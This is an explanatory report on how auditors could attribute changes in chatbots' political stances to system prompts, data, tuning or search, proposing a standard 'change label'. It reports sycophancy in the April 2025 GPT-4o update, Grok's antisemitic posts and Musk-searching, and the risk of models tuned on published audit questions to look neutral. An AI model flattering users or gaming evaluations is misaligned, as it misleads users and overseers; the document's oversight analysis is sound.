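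This is some of the best evidence that instructions can move a chatbot's political answers, because the wording is public and the changes have dates. But a general line about political incorrectness doesn't explain a leftward shift on abortion. xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, so if an auditor had compared the live product's answers from before and after that week, both the new instructions and the new model would have contributed to the difference.

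The antisemitic posts show that matching dates can also point to the wrong cause. Many observers blamed the line that xAI had added two days earlier. On 12 July xAI said that an update to the software around the model had instead reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI, the underlying model was not involved. The old instructions were not in the published prompt, so nobody could have found the cause by reading the repository.

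When users asked Grok 4 for its view on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts before answering. Simon Willison reproduced this in July 2025 and found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to do it. xAI later attributed the searches to the model's reasoning that, as an AI, it had no opinion, which led it to look for what xAI or Musk might have said. The company changed the prompt to stop the behaviour.

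Later tests fit this division between the prompt and the model. Brookings used the consumer product and found Grok had moved noticeably to the right. Schaul used the programming interface with the Post's own system prompt and found Grok still took left-leaning positions more often than right-leaning ones. xAI's instructions may have pushed the consumer product to the right without changing the underlying model's lean. The two tests used different questions and probably different versions of Grok, so this is only a plausible explanation. Running one version with and without xAI's published prompt would test that explanation directly.

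### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version's answers flattered users, endorsed poor decisions and reinforced their anger and doubts. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within five days, the same product name had applied to the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt.

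OpenAI then published an unusually detailed account of the cause. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes related to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believed that users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

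This is the same kind of interaction as the one between new data and new tuning in the fluoride example. If there were three changes, testing each one separately covered only four of the eight possible combinations, counting the original model. OpenAI could have built the other four, but it described its explanation of the likely causes as an early assessment and did not publish how much each change had contributed.

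OpenAI's tests had also missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy.

An audit of contested questions could easily have missed the change too. Suppose the old version supports fluoridation in 60% of its answers, whoever is asking. A sycophantic update might raise this to 80% for users who say they favour fluoride and lower it to 40% for users who say they oppose it. If the audit includes equal numbers of each, the average is still 60%, and a question that doesn't mention the user's opinion might also get the same answer as before.

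Anthropic's even-handedness measure might not detect this either, because a model that enthusiastically agrees with both sides treats them equally. But the measure of opposing perspectives could fall as the model stopped raising objections. OpenAI's political test, introduced six months after the incident, does count amplifying the user's views as a fault.

OpenAI considered the update fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later admitted that its release notes said too little about what had changed. Users noticed the problem within days because the flattery was obvious and appeared on every kind of topic. A ten-point shift in how often ChatGPT supports fluoridation would have been much harder to notice, and OpenAI would have had little reason to investigate it or publish an explanation.

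## What developers disclose now, and what a change label would need to say

Most releases cause no public outcry that would force the developer to explain what changed, so auditors depend on the documents that developers publish routinely and those that the law requires.

### What developers publish by choice

System cards describe a new model's training in general terms and report test results, such as Anthropic's even-handedness scores. They seldom link a change in a score to a particular change in training.

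Release notes and changelogs, such as OpenAI's API changelog, are more useful for dates. But developers write them for programmers, who need to know about tools and bugs, so a new approach to questions about abortion would probably not appear there.

Auditors can directly test only the published system prompts among these documents, by running the same model snapshot with each version. But Metaxa and Engler say the industry discloses prompt changes inconsistently, and even a full history of prompts would not explain a change like Opus 5's undocumented episode in September.

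OpenAI also publishes its Model Spec, the policy for model behavior that its training aims at. Each version is dated, so readers can compare it with the next. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, used a marked-up document to compare it with the previous version and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. The comparison also revealed details that the announcement obscured. For example, the changes OpenAI described as retiring style guidance included playing down an instruction to love humanity.

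OpenAI's revised Model Spec seems to change little on contested questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it keeps objectivity as a strong default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely on a guess that the user would like it. An auditor who finds a shift in stance after October therefore can't easily attribute it to the revision. The revision does add guidance on using memories and earlier conversations, so an auditor could more easily connect it to a change in how much answers differ between users.

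Even a clear change in the Spec would not show that a model had changed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and says it usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can lag behind the text, teach something that conflicts with it, or generalise in unintended ways. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI again admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. If a stance shifted in December, the auditor would also need to know which version of the Spec the release was trained on.

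In the Spec, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI keeps this promise, a deliberate slant in ChatGPT cannot come from its system messages. An accidental slant would not break the promise, and other businesses that use OpenAI's models can write any prompts that OpenAI's rules allow.

OpenAI released a set of test scenarios called Model Spec Evals and charted how well successive models follow each part of the Spec. It scored older models against newer rules and believes this had a small effect on the results. Scoring an older and a newer model against both versions of the rules would show how much of an improvement came from the change in models.

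Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grades disclosure across the industry. The latest edition of its index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the companies did worse than before. Part of the drop may be because the researchers had added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists one model per company, such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3. A high score would therefore mean that a company had documented one model well, but an outsider might still not know what had changed since the previous one.

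### What the law requires

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients instead of the public. The main rules in Europe and the United States direct some information to the public and some to private recipients.

| Rule | Who sees the information | Does a new release require an update? |
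|---|---|---|
| EU training-content summary | Everyone | Yes, if the description of the training data changes |
| EU model documentation | Authorities on request; businesses that build on the model see part of it | Yes |
| US budget office memo on federal purchases | The agency buying the model | Only if the agency asks for one |
| California's AB 2013, on training data | Everyone | Yes, if the release materially changes how the system performs |
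| California's SB 53, on frontier models | Everyone, with some redactions | Yes, for a new or substantially modified model |

The EU summary would help most with identifying new data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must list large public datasets, the names of their crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped. Small companies may list fewer domains. The template (European Commission, 2025) also has a field for links to previous versions of the summary. An auditor could compare two lists of domains and see whether a health authority's website had dropped out. But a small campaign site might fall outside the top 10%, and the list doesn't show how much of a site's text was about fluoride.

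Developers were slow to comply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major company. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which entered the European market a month later, shows that large companies have begun to comply. Models from before August 2025 may have no summary until August 2027, so comparisons between releases will often lack a summary for the older model.

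When a developer builds a version on a model that is already on the European market, the new summary may cover only the added data, but it must name the original model, which would reveal that the two share a base. Two versions may also share one summary if its contents would be the same for both. A shared summary is weaker evidence that the versions trained on the same text, because it describes the data only in broad terms.

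The EU's confidential documentation contains more of what an auditor needs. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), companies that sign the voluntary code update this documentation for new versions and keep the old documents for ten years. On the accompanying *Model Documentation Form*, they describe the training process in about 400 words, including what they designed the model to optimise for, and explain how and why they made their main design choices in about 200. Those answers might reveal a new policy on contested questions, but only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can see them, and only when their legal tasks require it. The code encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation but doesn't oblige them to.

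The form also has a gap in its question about which models a new one derives from, because the question covers only models "previously placed on the market". If a company builds two releases on a base model it never sold, it can write "N/A" for both.

The US memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets rules for language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies must request model, system or data cards and a few other documents. They may also request system prompts, details of filters, the steps in training that affect accuracy, and the methods and results of bias tests. These would cover much of what attribution requires, but agencies need not publish them. A footnote suggests only that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the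 budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The memo also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. An agency can't apply this rule without knowing what caused a model's lean. A new release that leans further left could get the same bias score whether the lean came from a hidden instruction in post-training, which would break the rule, or was a side effect of raters preferring a certain tone, which would not.

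California's two laws took effect in January 2026. AB 2013 requires a public, high-level summary of training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets and the dates when the developer first used them. Those dates could help an auditor, because a dataset first used after the old release can't have influenced it. The law also covers fine-tuning data, but because the summary only has to be high-level, developers can disclose very little. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a company could comply with it fully without mentioning abortion or immigration.

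### The fields of a change label

A change label would be a short standard document, issued with each release, that states what the developer changed since the previous one. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) calls for similar disclosures about training data, design choices and feedback, along with a model card that quantifies bias. A change label would apply this to pairs of releases and would need six fields.

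| Field | Cause it helps to separate | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: reused, trained further or new | New pretraining data, or a change in model size | Ask about events after the old cutoff, with search off |
| Data dates and major changes in sources | New data, including new evidence | Estimate the effective cutoff and compare the EU summaries |
| Post-training changes on contested topics | Policy tuning | Compare affected topics with control questions |
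| System prompt, old and new | New instructions | Run both prompts on one snapshot |
| Search and routing changes | New sources, or a different model answering | Repeat the questions with search off, and inspect the pages consulted |
| Results on fixed questions for both releases | None alone; shows the size of the shift | Rerun the questions while both snapshots are available |

The entry on the base model should cover bases that the company never released, which would close the gap in the EU form. It should also give a range for the model's size, since larger models may lean differently. If a new release reuses an earlier base without further pretraining, new pretraining text can be ruled out as a cause of changed answers, as it was for DeepSeek's V4-Flash.

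The label needs a threshold for data changes, or developers will either list everything or decide for themselves what counts as major. Developers could report any source whose share of the training text rose or fell by more than one percentage point, plus any smaller source they added specifically for a contested topic. They should also name the models that generated example answers, because a new release can inherit an older model's tendency to refuse or stay neutral.

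The post-training field is the most important one for identifying policy tuning and the hardest for outsiders to check. It should list the topics the developer targeted and quote any rules for raters or AI graders. If there were no such changes, the developer should have to write "none". Control questions can test part of this disclosure. If a label lists only a new rule about election candidates but answers on fluoride and private fireworks also become more neutral, the rule doesn't fully explain the change. A false "none" could still go undetected unless a regulator compared it with the confidential documentation.

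The system prompt entry should include the instructions for search, memory and other tools, which Anthropic leaves out of its published prompts. The developer would also list changes to the search index, the kinds of question that trigger a search, and the models a question may be routed to. These can change between releases, so the developer would also need to add dated updates to the label.

The developer should run the fixed questions on both releases with both system prompts. This takes two more runs than testing each release only with the prompt it shipped with, and it shows whether the effect of changing the prompt depends on the model. Publishing the full answers would let others look for changes in emphasis and hedging that a count of supportive answers misses.

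### A label for an invented release

Suppose an invented company replaces its model Alder 4 with Alder 4.1 in September and issues this label.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Reused from Alder 4, same size, no further pretraining |
| Data | Pretraining text unchanged, to February 2026; new example answers on medicine, written by Alder 4 |
| Post-training on contested topics | No rules added or removed; raters now favour answers that give the size of an effect |
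| System prompt | One sentence added: "On local policy, give the main considerations before any recommendation." |
| Search and routing | Health questions now trigger a search of a medical index; routing unchanged |
| Fixed questions | Support for fluoridation in the chat product: 61% before, 42% after |

The company also reports support for fluoridation with search switched off. Each figure comes from 1,600 differently worded requests.

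| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alder 4 | 60% | 50% |
| Alder 4.1 | 58% | 48% |

With search off, support falls by 12 points from the old release to the new one. The new system prompt accounts for most of the drop, lowering support by 10 points with either model. Changing the model lowers support by 2 points with either prompt. That is within the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points for a difference between two cells and about 2.5 after averaging the two comparisons, so the new post-training may have had no effect on this question.

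In the chat product, where search is on, support falls by 19 points. The extra 7 points are probably a real change, since their margin of error is about 5 points if the company used the same number of requests. The new medical index is the most likely cause. To check this, an auditor could give Alder 4.1 a search tool restricted to the websites it used before. If support rises by about 7 points, the new sources explain the rest of the change. Whether this was an evidence update would depend on what those sources contain.

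An outsider can rerun all four cells of the second table if both snapshots are available through an API. The claim about the base model is also partly testable. If Alder 4.1 can describe many events from April 2026 with search off, it has probably had more training on recent text than is disclosed on the label. Outsiders have no comparable way to test the claim about raters.

### Objections to a label

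Several fields of a change label would reveal little about trade secrets. DeepSeek has already disclosed reusing a base model, and Anthropic publishes its main system prompts. Developers may have a stronger objection to disclosing rater instructions and data sources, which competitors could copy. The European Commission requires less detail about some kinds of training data than others to protect trade secrets. A public label could summarise the instructions and sources while a regulator or auditor sees the full text. Rules about how to answer questions on abortion deserve less protection, because they give competitors hardly any technical advantage and affect what millions of people read.

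Another objection is that developers would train their models on the published questions, perhaps to look neutral or to make a new release repeat its predecessor's answers to those questions while its other answers shift. An outside body could write a second set and keep it private. If support for fluoridation moved by 1 point on the published questions and 12 on the private ones, the published results would be unreliable. But the developer can see private questions in its records once someone sends them, so the outside body would need fresh questions for every release. It would also have to put them to the old and new models at about the same time, so the old snapshot would have to remain in service.

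Cost is a weaker objection for a large developer. AI Watchman's requests to GPT-5 cost about 5 to 7 cents per answer. At that price, 128,000 answers (1,600 requests on each of 20 topics in four combinations) would cost roughly $6,000 to $9,000. Staff time and legal review would probably cost more. A small company might struggle to do this for every minor update, so a requirement could apply only to widely used products.

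The hardest objection is that developers often don't know why their models' answers changed. OpenAI could offer only an early assessment of what had gone wrong with GPT-4o. Some influences are also unintended. Rozado suggests raters may choose the answers they think their employer wants even if nobody asks them to, in which case the developer would have no instruction to report.

A label can still be useful in such cases because it records what the developer changed, which the developer should know, without requiring an explanation for the shift in answers. If the developer honestly reports no new rules on contested topics and the answers still move by 12 points, a deliberate policy is unlikely and a side effect becomes the leading explanation. The developer should be able to write "unexplained" next to a result. Otherwise it will be tempted to give the most convenient cause, and readers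 may mistake a guess for a finding.

### Snapshots, monitoring, auditor access and ablations

A label covers only the questions someone thought to include. If old snapshots stayed available, an auditor could ask new questions later, for example if a public argument about fluoride began a year after the release. Under the EU's code, companies keep a model's documentation for ten years, but they can withdraw the model much sooner, as OpenAI is about to do with the dated GPT-5 snapshots. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but that doesn't help outsiders who can't send those models questions. Keeping an old model in full commercial service is expensive, but a slow, limited service for researchers would be cheaper and good enough for most comparisons.

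An auditor could not tell from model snapshots alone whether a change in answers came from the training data or the tuning. The auditor would also need the old system prompt and, for questions about current events, some record of what search returned at the time.

Independent monitoring needs the least cooperation from developers. Rozado proposes organisations that would continuously measure political and other biases, partly because Rozado considers it inadequate to leave neutrality to developers. Metaxa and Engler want researchers to question models daily or weekly on many topics, as social scientists follow the same people for years. They call for shared infrastructure, cheaper access for researchers, public funding, and laws protecting auditors from legal action by the companies they study.

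Monitoring can show when a change happened and detect changes missing from any label. It also preserves answers that would otherwise disappear. Metaxa and Engler accept that it can't prove what caused a change, so it could complement a label but not replace it. If answers shifted on a day when the developer reported no changes, that would be a reason to demand an explanation.

They recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, which is enough to detect a large change in the answer to one question. With 20 repetitions, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a margin of about 31. Detecting smaller shifts requires averaging over many questions. Twenty repetitions of AI Watchman's prompts would cost $3,000 to $4,200 per round for GPT-5, or about $80,000 to $110,000 a year at one round every two weeks. A university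 department could hardly pay that for every major model, which supports the case for shared infrastructure.

Auditors with access to a developer's records could check the fields that outsiders can't. They could read the rater instructions, search the example answers for mentions of fluoride, and test saved versions of the model from different stages of training. The EU's AI Office has some of the necessary powers. But a confidential audit helps the public only if the auditor can publish conclusions, such as confirming that a label is accurate, without the developer's approval. The auditor would also need independent funding, since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

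Only the developer, or an auditor with the same tools, can run an ablation, which means building a version of the model with one change left out. This would supply the missing combination of new pretraining data and old post-training. Repeating all the post-training could be expensive for a large model. Google DeepMind's comparison of partly trained and finished Gemini models suggests that repeating only the training on example answers might be enough, but the comparison didn't test stances on contested questions.

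A rule could require developers to run an ablation only when the base model is new and answers on a contested topic have moved by more than, say, ten points, measured with the same system prompt and search switched off. Developers would have to save the old example answers, rater comparisons and training settings in advance. Otherwise they might be unable to reconstruct the old tuning to find out why the answers had changed.
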